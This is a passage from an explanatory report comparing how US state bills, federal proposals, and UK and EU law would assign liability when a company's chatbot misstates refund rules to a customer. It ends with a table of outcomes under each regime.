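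The bill is based on a model bill written by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and it is now before the Appropriations Committee. To become law, it still has to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature.

Many other states are considering bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific state bills in 2026. The approaches MultiState describes range from joint liability for developers and deployers to safe harbours for companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

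### Congress and the question of state law

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Dick Durbin (Democrat) introduced the main federal liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill covers AI components built into larger systems and would allow liability for deployers as well as developers.

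According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI product for their own commercial use. An airline that only switches on a vendor's assistant is a deployer, but one that rewrites the assistant's instructions, connects a refund tool and adds its own AI subagents might be a developer, with heavier duties on design and warnings. Most companies adapt the models they use, so a court would have to decide how much adaptation is substantial.

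Later proposals focus less on customers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill on liability for AI agents on 1 October 2026, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as limited to hacking incidents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The airline's customer could use that act only if the underlying model were at fault, which is seldom the simplest explanation for a misstated refund rule.

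Federal law could also remove state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress can displace them by statute, a step called pre-emption. Three drafts in 2026 tried to do so:

- A Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would put a duty of care on developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) points out that it would pre-empt certain state AI rules while allowing states to give people greater protection.
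- Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
- Senate negotiators worked on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies that would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

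A federal statute that overrode all "state AI laws" would probably cover California's section 1714.46 and Utah's rule, since both are expressly about AI. Contract law, negligence and the Restatement's agency rules do not mention AI, so they would probably survive unless Congress went much further. The customer would lose little, because she would rely on those general rules and section 1714.46 bars an argument that has never succeeded.

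All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, were preparing AI bills on testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

In 2024, the American Law Institute began a project on the same questions, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, led by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. Unlike the Institute's Restatements, its Principles recommend what courts and legislatures should do, so this project can propose rules that no court has yet adopted. Such projects usually take years to finish.

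### Strict liability, negligence or no new law

Supporters of the New Jersey bill argue for strict liability. Ross Barnes, the founder of an AI consulting firm, told Giella that customers do not care whether bad advice came from a person or a model and only want to know who is responsible. He also expects one state's rule to spread, because companies would rather build to the strictest standard than run fifty versions. That is plausible for a developer that sells the same chatbot everywhere, but less so for a hotel chain, which could easily have its assistant decline refund questions from one state. Barnes also warned against rules that lock in today's technology, and would instead regulate how companies deploy and supervise chatbots.

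Lior makes the economic argument, for AI accidents generally, that a company that pays for every error will take all the precautions worth taking. This depends on customers claiming compensation. In the earlier example, a $20,000 automatic check prevents $117,000 of the $130,000 that customers lose each year, so a company that compensated all of them would buy it. If only one customer in ten claims, the company pays $13,000 a year without the check and $21,300 with it ($20,000 for the check and $1,300 for the remaining claims), so a company that looks only at its own costs would not buy it.

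New York's 30-day cure has the same weakness, as does every rule that depends on people pursuing small sums. Regulators are better placed because they can count all the errors in a company's logs. In this example, two $5,000 penalties a year would make the check worth buying.

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Schneier and the data scientist Sanders argue for treating AI like a human representative. A company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by its human writers, they write, so it should also be liable for those an AI writes. Otherwise it would have a reason to replace its staff with cheaper software and avoid liability. They accept that some AI services might then be unprofitable, and see nothing in the law that requires anyone to accommodate untrustworthy systems.

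Their principle is easier to defend than their figures. They estimate that Google's overviews produce 16,000 errors a second by applying a 10% error rate to more than five trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an overview. The principle is narrower than strict liability, though readers could confuse the two. An employer is not liable for every mistake a clerk makes. The customer wins in Versions A and C but may need a contract claim in Version B, as under Ayres and Balkin's comparison with a clerk.

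A negligence rule makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. Its defenders include Ramakrishnan, who supports it for large general-purpose models, and the withdrawn European directive tried to keep it workable by easing the burden of proof. For a customer who lost $250, the difficulty is the cost of bringing a claim. Presumptions help only partly, because she would still need a lawyer to use them.

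The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes the third position, that existing law is enough. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports the taskforce's view that the common law can adapt to AI as it has to earlier technologies. The taskforce acknowledged that strict product liability in England mostly excludes pure software, and noted that the Law Commission is reviewing those rules.

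The Trump administration has also preferred lawsuits to new regulation, for its own reasons. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether American law covers AI agents that go rogue, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicts conflicts over who pays. These doubts are much stronger for an AI system that breaks into a stranger's computer than for one that misquotes its owner's refund rules, because in the second case the customer knows whom to sue and the company invited her to ask.

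The case for leaving the law alone is therefore stronger for deployers than for developers. But disputes over a few hundred dollars rarely produce binding precedent, so companies may keep refusing to pay such claims. A short statute like New York's would settle the matter more cheaply than twenty years of small claims, if it stated plainly that the customer can sue.

### The four versions under each regime

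The customer's loss in the table is $250, assuming she would otherwise have bought the rival's $650 ticket. For the state laws and bills, a hotel or shop is a safer example of a deployer than an airline, because the Airline Deregulation Act could block state rules on an airline's prices and services. "Vendor" in Version B means FareCheck.

| Regime | A (invented rule) and C (copied rule) | B (vendor's old rule) | D (credit that staff left in place) | Loss covered | What has to be proved |
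|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: section 1714.46 with negligence law | Deployer | Deployer, perhaps vendor | Deployer | $250 | Carelessness, reasonable reliance and causation |
| Utah: section 13-77-102 with the Consumer Sales Practices Act | Doubtful, since no employee knew | Doubtful, for the same reason | Deployer | $2,000, as the larger sum | A deceptive practice, usually a knowing one |
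| US regulators: FTC or, for airlines, the Department of Transportation | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Mainly penalties and orders | An answer likely to mislead a reasonable customer, with no need for intent |
| UK: Competition and Markets Authority | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Fines, and possibly compensation | A misleading practice likely to affect the purchase |
| EU: revised Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | None without injury, property damage or lost data | Does not arise |
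| EU: withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Deployer, if at fault | Deployer or vendor, if at fault | Deployer, if at fault | Whatever national law covers | Fault and reliance, with the link from fault to answer sometimes presumed |
| New York bill | Deployer | Deployer only | Deployer, if the credit counts as misleading information | $250, unless cured within 30 days | A materially wrong answer and a resulting loss |
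| New Jersey bill | Deployer, perhaps developer | Deployer, perhaps vendor | Deployer, perhaps developer | $250, if lost money is an "injury" | That the chatbot caused the loss, whatever care the provider took |
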